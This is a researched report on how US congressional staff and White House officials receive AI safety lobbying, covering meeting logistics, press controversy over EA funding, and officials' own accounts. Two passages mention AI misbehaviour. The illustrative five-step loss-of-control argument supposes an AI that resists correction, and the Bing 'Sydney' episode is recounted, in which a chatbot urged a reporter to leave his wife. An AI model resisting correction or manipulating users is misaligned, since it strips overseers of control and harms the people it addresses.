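# How congressional staff and civil servants describe AI safety lobbying

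## How a policy office hears a pitch

AI safety lobbying is the attempt to persuade governments to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The people who do it, here called AI safety advocates, have met hundreds of legislators, legislative staff and officials since 2023, mainly in Washington and London. Most advocates work for non-profits. Some ask for modest measures such as money for government testing of AI models. Others want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Many of these requests are motivated by fear of loss of control, the possibility that an advanced AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can stop it.

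Some legislators have signed public statements after meeting with AI safety advocates, while some staff have complained to reporters about the advocates' manner and who pays them. Which habits lose advocates a hearing and which parts of a pitch persuade depend partly on the argument and partly on the listener's working conditions.

### Who takes the meeting

In Congress, the person hearing a pitch is usually a staffer, who works for a legislator or committee, studies issues, meets outside groups and advises on bills. The Partnership for Public Service's *Serving the People* counts more than 17,000 House and Senate staff, but few in any one office handle policy. House offices in Washington typically have eight to fifteen staff and Senate offices up to 25, according to *Meet your Member of Congress Staff*, a guide from the conservative campaign group Heritage Action.

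A legislative assistant covers a set of issues, researches them, drafts bills and advises the member. According to the staff-data company LegiStorm, the job also includes meeting lobbyists. A legislative director supervises the assistants and makes the final recommendation on an issue. The chief of staff runs the office and judges how a proposal would affect the member politically. The College of American Pathologists warns the doctors it represents that meetings at that level usually require an existing relationship, so an advocate without contacts starts with the legislative assistant. Titles are only a rough guide because duties can vary from one office to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2020), which analysed job advertisements from members' offices.

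One staffer may cover education, science and technology, and agriculture, in an example from the MIT Communication Lab, which coaches scientists. Surveys from 2017 and 2019, summarised by LegBranch, a site about Congress's capacity, found that the average legislative staffer works on two to six issue areas every day. Most staff with a policy portfolio had only one or two years' experience on Capitol Hill. An advocate can therefore expect to meet a quick learner who has never studied AI and has four other subjects to cover.

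Guides for visitors disagree about how long the meeting lasts. The MIT Communication Lab and the American Mathematical Society's *Basics for your Hill visit* both say 15 to 30 minutes. *Congressional Meetings 101*, from the medical research lobbying group Research!America, tells visitors to plan for ten minutes and treat 15 as the limit. The Ecological Society of America's *Meeting with your lawmakers* also puts the average at about ten, with more time possible from committee staff. COMPASS, which trains scientists to talk to policymakers, tells them to plan for five and hope for 30. These figures are coaching advice and don't seem to be based on timed meetings, but half an hour is clearly a good result. The meeting may also take place in a hallway while the staffer reads email.

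The staffer uses that time to decide which requests are worth passing to the member, and then has to retell the case without the advocate's help. The MIT Communication Lab and Research!America therefore strongly emphasize the ask, the specific action that an advocate requests, such as backing a bill or signing a letter. An ask is easier to retell accurately than an argument. COMPASS, which takes no positions on legislation, tells scientists that they can also be useful without an ask, by supplying credible and timely information.

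Committee staff matter most once a bill exists. They tend to know their subject better and stay longer than staff in members' own offices. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center from about 2019, drew on the views of more than 140 staffers, former members, lobbyists and experts, who described committee staff as the people who evaluate technical claims, supply contacts and make decisions on legislation.

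House procedure accounts for much of that influence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (2025), a committee's majority-party leaders and their staff first pick out the small share of bills they think deserve more work. The chair can then offer a complete replacement text, or have staff draft a bill that reflects the chair's own preferences. At the markup, the meeting where members vote on amendments, every provision of the chosen text stays unless the committee adopts a member's amendment to change it. An advocate who persuades a committee staffer a month earlier may therefore get a clause into the text without a vote. Once the text is set, an advocate needs a member to offer an amendment and a majority to support it, and House rules generally require only 24 hours' notice of the text.

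Officials in government departments and agencies hear pitches under different rules. A career civil servant keeps the post when the government changes and wants to know whether existing law and budgets allow the proposed action. A political appointee, who arrives with an administration and usually leaves with it, also has to ask whether the White House wants the action taken. The nearest equivalent in London is a minister's special adviser. None of these officials can sponsor a bill, but they can write guidance, steer money the legislature has already granted, and tell legislative staff what would work in practice. The Belfer Center's interviewees said staff often consult executive-branch experts before drafting.

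Advocates also compete with industry lobbyists for meetings. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or roughly 360 people. Moran writes for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, and he wants Congress to rebuild the technology office it closed in 1995. The Belfer Center study is less partisan and supports the general point. A former staffer told its researchers that outsiders propose the vast majority of meetings, and that an office short of time may rely on whichever organisation can keep coming back.

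The study also listed reasons why outside expertise often fails to help. Sometimes the messenger is biased, the policy implications are unclear, or the material is too dense to use quickly. The study covered science and technology in general and was written before the AI safety visits began, but its list closely matches the complaints about advocates.

### Habits from the forums

Many AI safety advocates learned to argue in writing, among people who already agreed that the subject mattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well, and started it with long series of posts meant to be read in order. The Effective Altruism Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. For years these sites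 were among the few places where anyone discussed AI catastrophe at length, so people who took up the subject early read them, wrote for them and picked up their habits. Other advocates came through law, party politics or computer science and have never posted on either site.

Forum-style arguments are long, state probabilities explicitly, and answer objections in advance. An invented example is "I'd say 15%, though that depends on your definition of catastrophe, and there are four standard objections I should deal with first." This works well on a forum, where a stated number lets critics disagree precisely, readers can skip what they already know, and answering objections in the post shortens the discussion that follows. A staffer in a meeting can't skip ahead, and may first hear of the objections when the advocate tries to refute them.

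Long-chain reasoning is an argument whose conclusion depends on many steps, each of which the listener must accept. An example, again invented, is "Once you grant that it will have goals, and that we can't check them, the rest more or less follows." When the argument is written out, a critic can see exactly which step to attack, and a reader can stop at one step and come back to it the next day.

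Insider vocabulary is familiar to advocates but strange to most staff. A regular LessWrong reader would follow an invented sentence like "My p(doom) went up because alignment isn't keeping pace." "Alignment" is the work of making an AI system's goals match its makers' intentions, and "p(doom)" is the speaker's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. "X-risk", short for existential risk, covers human extinction and comparable disasters. These terms save space on a forum where readers know the definitions, but they can mislead in a policy office. A congressional staffer who hears "alignment" may think of party positions.

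Forum writers call the underlying difficulty "inferential distance", meaning the number of unfamiliar ideas a listener must take in before a claim makes sense. This differs from the number of steps in an argument, because a staffer may understand every step and still reject the third, or may be ready to agree with a claim that nobody has explained in familiar terms.

Whether a staffer suspects ideological motives depends on the staffer as well as the visitor. A suspicious staffer comes to believe that the visitor serves a creed, or the donors behind it, and talks about safety because it is more presentable. Forums encourage openness about shared commitments, because a declared affiliation tells readers which premises to expect and which interests to discount. Congressional staff interpret the same facts differently. In the surveys that LegBranch summarises, 65% of staff identified as strong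 partisans, and their work gives them an interest in whose side a visitor is on. Several groups with the same funder can look to them like astroturf, a campaign that resembles a grassroots movement but that a few backers organise and pay for. The placement of donor-funded fellows in congressional offices gave them grounds for that suspicion.

Some staff told the Belfer Center's researchers that they were happy to use a biased source as long as they knew which way it leaned. Others doubted that junior staff without technical training could correct for the bias. By the first group's reasoning, an advocate is better off naming a funder than leaving staff to find out.

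### Five steps in half an hour

The cost of long-chain reasoning is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an advocate argues for the danger of loss of control like this:

1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at most mental work.
2. Those systems will pursue goals over long periods with little supervision.
3. Developers will be unable to verify that the goals are the ones they intended.
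4. A system with the wrong goals will resist correction.
5. Its resistance will succeed.

A sympathetic staffer judges each of the five steps 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the staffer should think the whole sequence less likely than not, even though each step seems probable.

That figure is the probability of the conclusion only if every step is necessary. There may be another route to the same end, in which governments and companies hand over decisions bit by bit until they cannot take them back. If the staffer gives that route a 20% chance in the cases where the original chain fails, the total rises to about 46%. Each step also has to be rated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Somebody who has accepted the first three steps has reason to rate the fourth higher than they would have on its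 own, and if each step gets 95%, the probability of the whole chain is 77%. A critic can make nearly any forecast look doubtful by splitting it into enough steps and lowering the probability of each a little.

A 33% chance of losing control of AI would justify a good deal of legislation, but in a real meeting the staffer may never get as far as multiplying the probabilities. If each of the five steps takes three minutes to explain and two for questions, the argument fills 25 minutes of a 30-minute meeting. That leaves five minutes for greetings, the ask and any talk of which committee has the bill. A staffer called away to a vote after 15 minutes has heard three premises and no conclusion. In the ten-minute meeting that Research!America describes, the advocate has time for two premises.

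The request also depends on this particular bill reducing the danger. If that too is 80% likely, the chance that the argument holds and the bill helps is about 26%.

The MIT Communication Lab tells visitors to begin with the ask, and the Ecological Society of America tells them to make at most three main points. Following this advice means the staffer has heard the ask even if time runs out, though the argument is no shorter. An advocate can also choose an ask that depends on fewer steps. For example, a rule that companies must report dangerous behaviour by their systems makes sense to someone who accepts the first two steps (64% on the same assumptions) and has no opinion on the other three.

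### How far to trust the accounts

Little of what staff think of AI safety advocates reaches the public directly. Reporters often quote staff without naming them, since few staffers have permission to speak for their employers. Anonymity lets staff speak frankly, but it also lets them attack people they resent without consequences. Readers usually can't tell whether the speaker has met fifty advocates or one, and the reporter has probably chosen the most pointed quote. Research interviews have some of the same problems. For example, the Belfer Center study's estimate that about 90% of the material an office receives is unsolicited comes from a single unnamed former staffer.

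Politeness distorts things in the opposite direction. Congressional offices want good relations with constituents, as Research!America notes, and a staffer who calls a briefing fascinating may simply be polite because the job calls for it. Such remarks often come secondhand, usually from the advocate who made the pitch. Advocates know about this problem, and the campaign group ControlAI has a test for telling sincere interest from courtesy.

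Advocates who write up their meetings are assessing their own work, often for readers who include donors and possible recruits. Friendly meetings are pleasant to remember and easy to count, which may skew these accounts towards success. Reports of failure can be biased too, because the writer may be arguing for a different strategy or organisation. In either case, the advocate saw only the meeting and has no record of what the staffer told the member afterwards.

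Research!America warns that people from outside a member's district or state struggle to get an appointment at all, so a national group's list of meetings also leans towards offices with some prior interest or a local connection. Surveys of staff are similarly limited to those who reply. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that 81% of senior staff surveyed in late 2023 by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, felt overwhelmed by their jobs. But only 138 of the more than 2,700 people invited answered, and the most overwhelmed may well have been too busy to reply. An earlier survey, described in LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018), drew 525 replies from over 12,000 staff.

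Public records of bills, cosponsors, signatures and votes avoid some of these faults, because a legislator who signs something takes a political risk that a staffer doesn't take by giving a compliment. But these records rarely show which meeting, if any, led to the signature.

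## What the press reported about motives and manner

Press coverage of AI safety advocates between 2023 and the summer of 2026 was mostly about who pays them. It barely mentioned long arguments or insider vocabulary. Most of the critics in these stories worked outside government, and several worked for the AI industry or invested in it.

### Fellows with outside salaries

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, recruits people with technical training and teaches them how policymaking works for about ten weeks. It then pays their salaries while they work for a year or two in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Fellows can talk to staff in the office where they work without having to request a meeting. The institute's first funding came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the EA-linked foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz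 and his wife.

Brendan Bordelon of Politico began a series on EA money in AI policy in late 2023, according to a LessWrong post, *Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles*. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Bordelon's October report in Fortune. Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation under majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had one. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two committees that were helping to write AI rules. Lazzaro adds that many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest, but doesn't identify those sources.

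Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, is the critic whose name recurs. He works outside government and has no evident stake in AI policy. According to *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, he told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest, and his worry was the AI industry. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

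In November 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, repeated Stretton's remark without a date in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The remark had first supported the idea that fellows were helping the AI industry. The Examiner was worried about EA support for limits on chip exports to China, which the leading chipmaker opposes, so the remark now supported almost the opposite idea, that fellows were working against part of the industry.

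The Examiner's main example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. Its other evidence came from profiles that Horizon had published, one of which described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls". The Examiner quoted nobody who had worked beside a fellow. An unnamed source close to Horizon, who knew the fellows socially, said some of them doubted both EA and export controls.

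Banks may have needed no prompting. The Examiner acknowledged that national security hawks also favour export controls, and Banks called his proposal an "America First" measure on Steve Bannon's podcast. Nvidia attacked the proposal as the work of "A.I. doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, a New York Times report excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The company stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. Its campaign against the measure shocked the Republicans who supported it.

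The Horizon Institute for Public Service told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves each fellow's work to the host office. Its July 2026 recruitment notice, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, repeats the last point. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently even while Open Philanthropy was incubating it, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes.

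This answers the charge that donors give the fellows orders. It doesn't fully answer the weaker charge that a donor only wants Congress to pay more attention to AI. Such a donor wouldn't need to give orders, since most fellows in 2023 had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology and would bring those subjects with them. Some did quite different work, though, including one who helped run the federal programme that sent out free COVID tests.

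### "Infiltration" and "cult"

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an opinion article from March 2024, covered beliefs as well as salaries. It warned of "new age ideologues" who think AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity, and relied heavily on who had worked with whom. One target was Edouard Harris, co-author of a State Department-funded report that likened the threat from AI to nuclear weapons. Harris said he was not an effective altruist. The article pointed to his years on LessWrong and a past collaboration with Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), while acknowledging that the nature of that collaboration was unclear.

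The editors later corrected two points. According to the corrected text, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that took $25 million from Open Philanthropy, "heavily shaped" President Biden's executive order on AI. The editors' note is loosely worded, but the first version seems to have described RAND as drafting the order. The other correction specifies that Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave a written statement and answered legislators' questions at a Senate forum. Both corrections concern how much influence the article's targets had, which was the article's subject.

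The same article contains the closest thing in this coverage to a complaint from civil servants. It cites a VentureBeat report of a "mutiny" among staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, who had learned that Paul Christiano was in line for a job at the government's new AI Safety Institute. Christiano is a safety researcher who, according to the article, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 50/50. This account reveals little about how officials receive lobbyists, because the staff are unnamed, their views are third-hand, and they were objecting to an appointment.

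The Daily Beast's evidence runs against the usual complaint about vocabulary. The article reports that Schumer repeatedly asked guests at his AI forum about their p(doom), and that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, gave hers as 15%. At least two senior people in Washington had picked up the term, though a legislative assistant who also covers five other subjects may not have.

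The most senior person to attack the movement's funding by name was David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a political appointee who had worked in the industry as a venture capitalist. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors in or near EA. These include Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt called the movement top-down.

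Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what the grants achieved.

Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on EA, gave better counterarguments. He told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the donors talk about, and that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. He answered the accusation that EA had become a quasi-religious movement by joking that a group saving 50,000 lives a year "would be some cult". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the criticism has since spread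 within the administration, which by September 2026 was attacking EA for promoting AI "doom".

Adelstein is right that a funder's identity doesn't make a warning false, but it does affect how much separate support a proposal has. If ten groups visit an office and one foundation funds eight of them, a staffer who counts ten separate endorsements is overestimating that support.

### Humans First

The astroturf charge fits Humans First better than any other group in this coverage. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest history. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. In January 2026 two people from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that works on AI risk, incorporated what became Humans First, and CAIS lent it start-up money. In March the group launched as a nonpartisan movement with a left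 and a right wing. In April it dropped the left wing and became a conservative organisation chaired by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol.

In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release. The prevailing view in the White House was the opposite, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

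The most vocal accuser was Jordan Schachtel, who publishes a newsletter called The Dossier. In its March article *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he called Humans First a vehicle for an EA agenda that conservatives would otherwise distrust. When Kremer took over, Schachtel treated her appointment as confirmation, calling her "window dressing" in The Dossier and noting that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Schachtel is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group with links to Sacks. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a campaign group critical of AI companies later found that apparently paid influencers had promoted his articles.

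Other accusers had similar connections. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs a super PAC opposed to strict AI rules, called it "concerning" that Humans First used a progressive fundraising platform. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a right-wing group that investigates non-profits, had discovered this. Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy with close ties to the industry's campaign, claimed, apparently wrongly, that the protesters in photos Humans First had posted on X were AI-generated. Nathan Leamer, who co-leads the super PAC's advocacy arm, compared Kremer to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille.

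The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) cites another critic, the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group that put the EA movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years and said the movement had hired Republican-connected lobbyists "to provide them cover". That total includes left-of-centre political causes and general grantmaking, so it can't be compared with Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion for AI risk.

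Kremer told the Examiner that she had taken no money from Moskovitz, didn't know him, and had joined after Humans First separated from CAIS. But she told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the CAIS loan, and she declined to say how large the loan was. She said the split from the left was practical, because the two sides organise differently and use different language. Transformer's reporter thought the astroturf accusations had also played a significant role. The reporter found the accusations mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington. Those may well include conversations among staff, but the article quotes no staffer.

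Humans First fits the definition of astroturf used here in that a few backers organised it and paid for its launch, but that doesn't settle whether the crowds at protests were real. A Fox News Digital review found thin attendance at five protests and a Green Party chapter among the organisers of another. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) took that review as proof of a left-wing front. Transformer's reporter went to a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people had come to stop a data centre. None of the protesters who spoke to the reporter seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. They had a real local grievance, but their presence is poor evidence of public support for testing AI models before release. Humans First has kept going, and in October it issued an "America First" AI platform,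 according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026).

### Slides and briefing papers

The press describes industry lobbyists in much calmer terms. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes lobbyists who bring slides and briefing papers and spend much of their time explaining how the technology works. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said this is the main thing his group does and that Congress wants to be educated. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said the lobbyists also had a constant theme, that America should not copy the European Union's AI law.

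Varun Krovi, who worked for the AI safety side as then head of government relations at the lobbying arm of CAIS, also praised this approach. He said that offering to answer technical questions builds trust "because you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". His advice conflicts somewhat with the MIT Communication Lab's rule that visitors should begin with their request, though it may suit a lobbyist who can return later. It also means that the two sides' methods overlapped. Krovi and Albright were assessing their own methods, and the Associated Press quoted no staffer on whether the briefings were useful.

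According to the report, lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign successful because Congress had not acted on any AI regulation. This is weak evidence that the slides worked, because Congress passes few bills on any subject and lobbyists who want no bill usually succeed. Academics offered another explanation, that members listen more readily to well-known technology companies than to impartial experts. Max Tegmark of MIT, who co-founded a campaign group on AI risk, compared academic lobbying to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

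Companies also have knowledge that Congress needs. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026) that governments are so far behind on AI that they often don't know what to ask. But *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington had always found Silicon Valley "culturally strange" and by October 2026 was also losing patience with AI executives.

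### Style, money or the claim itself

Some EA commentators think reporters apply a double standard. Politico's 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others against strict AI rules. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum excerpted the article and complained that its reporter, who had earlier written about EA's influence, "frames industry lobbying as business as usual but philanthropy as weird and possibly nefarious".

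The complaint has some force. Lazzaro described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert, but also mentioned that five technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. By comparison, Good Ventures, the Moskovitz family's other foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. But Nvidia's motives are well known, while a reporter has to explain why a Facebook billionaire would pay for a Senate office's AI adviser. Stretton's objection would apply equally to a fellow whose salary came from Nvidia.

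The two sides have also come to spend money in similar ways. The industry put together super PACs worth $100 million in 2025, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had given it $20 million. AI safety groups were also recruiting online content creators, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Each side now responds to criticism by pointing to the other's donors. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that when Transformer asked Leamer for comment on his own group, he replied with a list of Transformer's EA connections.

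Ten named people in this coverage, not counting journalists and organisations, criticise AI safety advocates or their funders, or doubt their warnings. None is a congressional staffer or a career civil servant. Sacks was a political appointee, two are members of Congress, and the other seven work outside government. Four of those seven (Schachtel, Andreessen, Dobson and Leamer) have ties to the industry or its campaign. Seven of the ten complaints are about money or whether a movement is genuine, and an eighth is about Kremer's past. None of the ten people objects to the length of a briefing or to a stated probability.

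The two members of Congress, who don't compete with advocates for money, were the only ones to address the warning itself. Both spoke to Politico in 2024. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI Task Force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He said his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected "an army of evil robots". Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier. He still said the fear might be justified, but he could not legislate on fear alone and needed to know what harm a law would stop. An advocate can answer that question during the meeting, unlike a complaint about donors.

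## First-hand accounts from congressional staff and officials

Almost nobody who has received a pitch from an AI safety advocate has described it publicly under their own name. The closest accounts come from a few technical advisers who worked in Congress and three politically appointed White House advisers. They describe in some detail what they received and what they could use, but say much less about visits from AI safety groups, so their accounts are mostly indirect evidence about advocates.

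### Letters from constituents

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers collaborate on research, interviewed ten current and former congressional staff on behalf of people worried about AI. The team wanted to know whether messages from constituents change legislators' attitudes, and found little direct evidence. Ten interviews can't measure influence, though they can show how an office works. Staffers also have good reason to tell any caller that letters matter. The project concerned ordinary people writing and phoning, so it reveals little about how staff view professional advocates.

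Scripted messages do poorly largely because of how offices process mail. The average House office received an estimated 65,000 emails in 2020, or about 1,250 a week. Staffers estimate that at least two-thirds of incoming messages are form emails, which an organisation writes and its supporters sign. Interns and junior staff log each message, group it with similar ones, and match it to a pre-approved reply. Most offices then summarise the mail, usually weekly. In 2015, about half of offices listed only the most common subjects in that summary, typically the top three or five, and only half showed it to the member. A quarter included constituents' own words, for example when a letter was unusual or its writer was important in the district.

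Fifty scripted emails about AI would make up 4% of an average week's email, and the member of Congress might never hear of them. But a junior staffer might well copy out one thoughtful letter from a county sheriff.

The number of concerned constituents can matter even when a staffer already agrees. In *you should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, a volunteer lobbyist reports that the first staffer they met already worried about extinction and had been urging the member to take it more seriously. The member kept replying that he needed to see his constituents make it a top priority. The account is secondhand, and its lesson suits the volunteer, who is recruiting for local lobbying groups. It is still a useful example of a case that had persuaded the staffer but stalled with the member, for a reason that better arguments wouldn't have fixed.

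### Technical advisers in the Senate

Some of the people who hear pitches in Congress know the technology better than their visitors do. Wagstaff (2025), a computer scientist who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described her work in the Senate in a slide talk. She analysed proposed AI bills, developed ideas for new ones, looked for partners in both parties, and trained her colleagues to use AI. She also met constituents, companies and federal agencies to learn what they wanted. Although she was a specialist with a doctorate, she also had to cover NASA, commercial space and aviation.

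Wagstaff told her audience that Congress worries about the same AI topics as everyone else, and listed safety, bias, deception, copyright, liability, environmental impacts, national security, education and elections. She didn't list loss of control or extinction separately. Both could fall under safety, but a Senate office might use that word for a chatbot that gives children bad medical advice, so an advocate who says only that they work on "AI safety" may leave the staffer thinking of a different problem.

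Booth, another former Senate adviser, now at Brown University, focused on existing law. *AI Governance and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor* covers the federal agencies with a role in AI, the general laws that apply to it, and the gaps that only legislation can fill, with particular attention to consumer protection in financial services. A staffer who thinks this way will want to know which agency or statute falls short before discussing a new one, and many arguments about superintelligence don't address that.

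A former staffer with three years in Congress recalls that a front-page New York Times story from February 2023 caught legislators' attention. The account was written for IDDP, a George Washington University institute that studies data and democracy. Times columnist Kevin Roose had published a long conversation with "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which had produced declarations of love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The former staffer had seen technology journalism catch lawmakers' attention before, but thought this was different.

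In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Ben Buchanan credits the same article with bringing AI to a new set of non-technical people. He was working on AI in the White House when it came out. Their agreement is more convincing because the two speakers worked in different branches of government and neither was trying to explain how to lobby. A staffer could retell Roose's story to a senator in a minute without any technical terms. But the story didn't show that AI might escape human control, so an advocate who relied on it would still have had to make that case.

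The former staffer also complained that, within weeks, much of the press had decided Congress was behind on AI. But dozens of relevant proposals were already before it, including bills from the 2021–2022 Congress. The complaint was about journalists, but an advocate who opens by telling staff that Congress has done nothing about AI could also annoy the people who drafted those bills. Asking staff to support an existing bill avoids this problem.

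### Twenty-seven requests before lunch

The fullest account from inside the executive branch is Dean Ball's. For five months in 2025, Ball was senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a small office that advises and coordinates but controls no budget. He was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July. Before and after his time in government, he wrote a newsletter sceptical of most proposals to regulate AI. After leaving, he became a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team working on its frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

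Ball described the job in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the month after he left, using a composite first morning written for effect. A new staffer has two hours to approve a State Department official's speech in Indonesia. Another department wants advice on spending $27 million that it must use within three months. Three countries are sending delegations, three congressional offices want help with draft bills, and 27 interest groups and lobbyists have asked for meetings. Giving each of the 27 groups 15 minutes would take six and three-quarter hours.

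Ball writes that a newcomer might have 20 or 30 minutes to think about each inquiry on the first day, about ten by the second week, and five at best by the end of the first month. He doesn't say how many of the 27 groups worked on AI safety or how many he agreed to see. If his figures are roughly right, an official who accepts a meeting gives that group far more time than most others get, but will have thought about its subject for only a few minutes beforehand.

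Ball also says that people in Washington deride those who spend too long trying to understand a problem as "admiring the problem". He thinks this derision is unwise and may help explain why Americans are so often dissatisfied with the government's solutions. Still, anyone who leaves the remedy until the end of a meeting risks the same derision from his colleagues.

Ball's office is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. On his first day he learned that his political enemies could obtain any unclassified message on his official devices and publish it with as little context as they liked. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, he said the law has a large effect on what federal employees will say. An official who privately finds an advocate persuasive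 has good reason to reply briefly and blandly, so a cool email is poor evidence that the pitch failed. Congressional staff can be more candid in writing because Congress exempted itself from the Act.

Advocates' reports of White House contacts need similar care. Ball writes that outsiders who exchange text messages with a twenty-something staffer will tell their friends that they "spoke with The White House", partly because it sounds impressive. That staffer may not even be allowed to walk around the West Wing unescorted. A group that reports a White House briefing may have met with the president's science adviser or with a recent hire.

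### Proposals an official can use

Ball had firm views about what belonged in the Action Plan when he took over drafting it. He told Statecraft that most government strategies only state that AI is important and carries risks. His plan made more than 90 recommendations, listing for each of several dozen objectives two to six actions that federal agencies could take under existing law and with existing money. Someone who wanted a recommendation included therefore had to name an agency, a power it already had, and a way to pay for the work, and the claim that AI could kill everyone, whether or not it is true, provides none of these.

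The government had also invited public comments and received more than 10,000. Ball found many of them helpful and a small number extremely so. He singled out specific, practical comments on electricity for data centres, which taught him about a subject he didn't know well. Groups representing dairy farmers gave him perspectives on AI that he would never have thought of. He wanted to include a section on agriculture in the plan but dropped it because he didn't have enough recommendations he was confident in. The same can happen to anyone who persuades an official that a problem is important but leaves the official to find the solution.

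Timing mattered a great deal. Ball wrote the first draft in about his first two weeks, relying mostly on research from before he joined the government. By late April the text was about 75% the same as the published version, and he spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree to it. Anyone who visited him in May would have been arguing about a nearly finished document. Ball concluded that the White House is a bad place to develop new ideas and that people must bring them "fully baked", so the best time to influence him was probably before he had the job, when he wrote a newsletter and had hours to read. He estimated that the White House chief of staff's time horizon was about ten days, which makes it hard to raise a danger that may be several years away.

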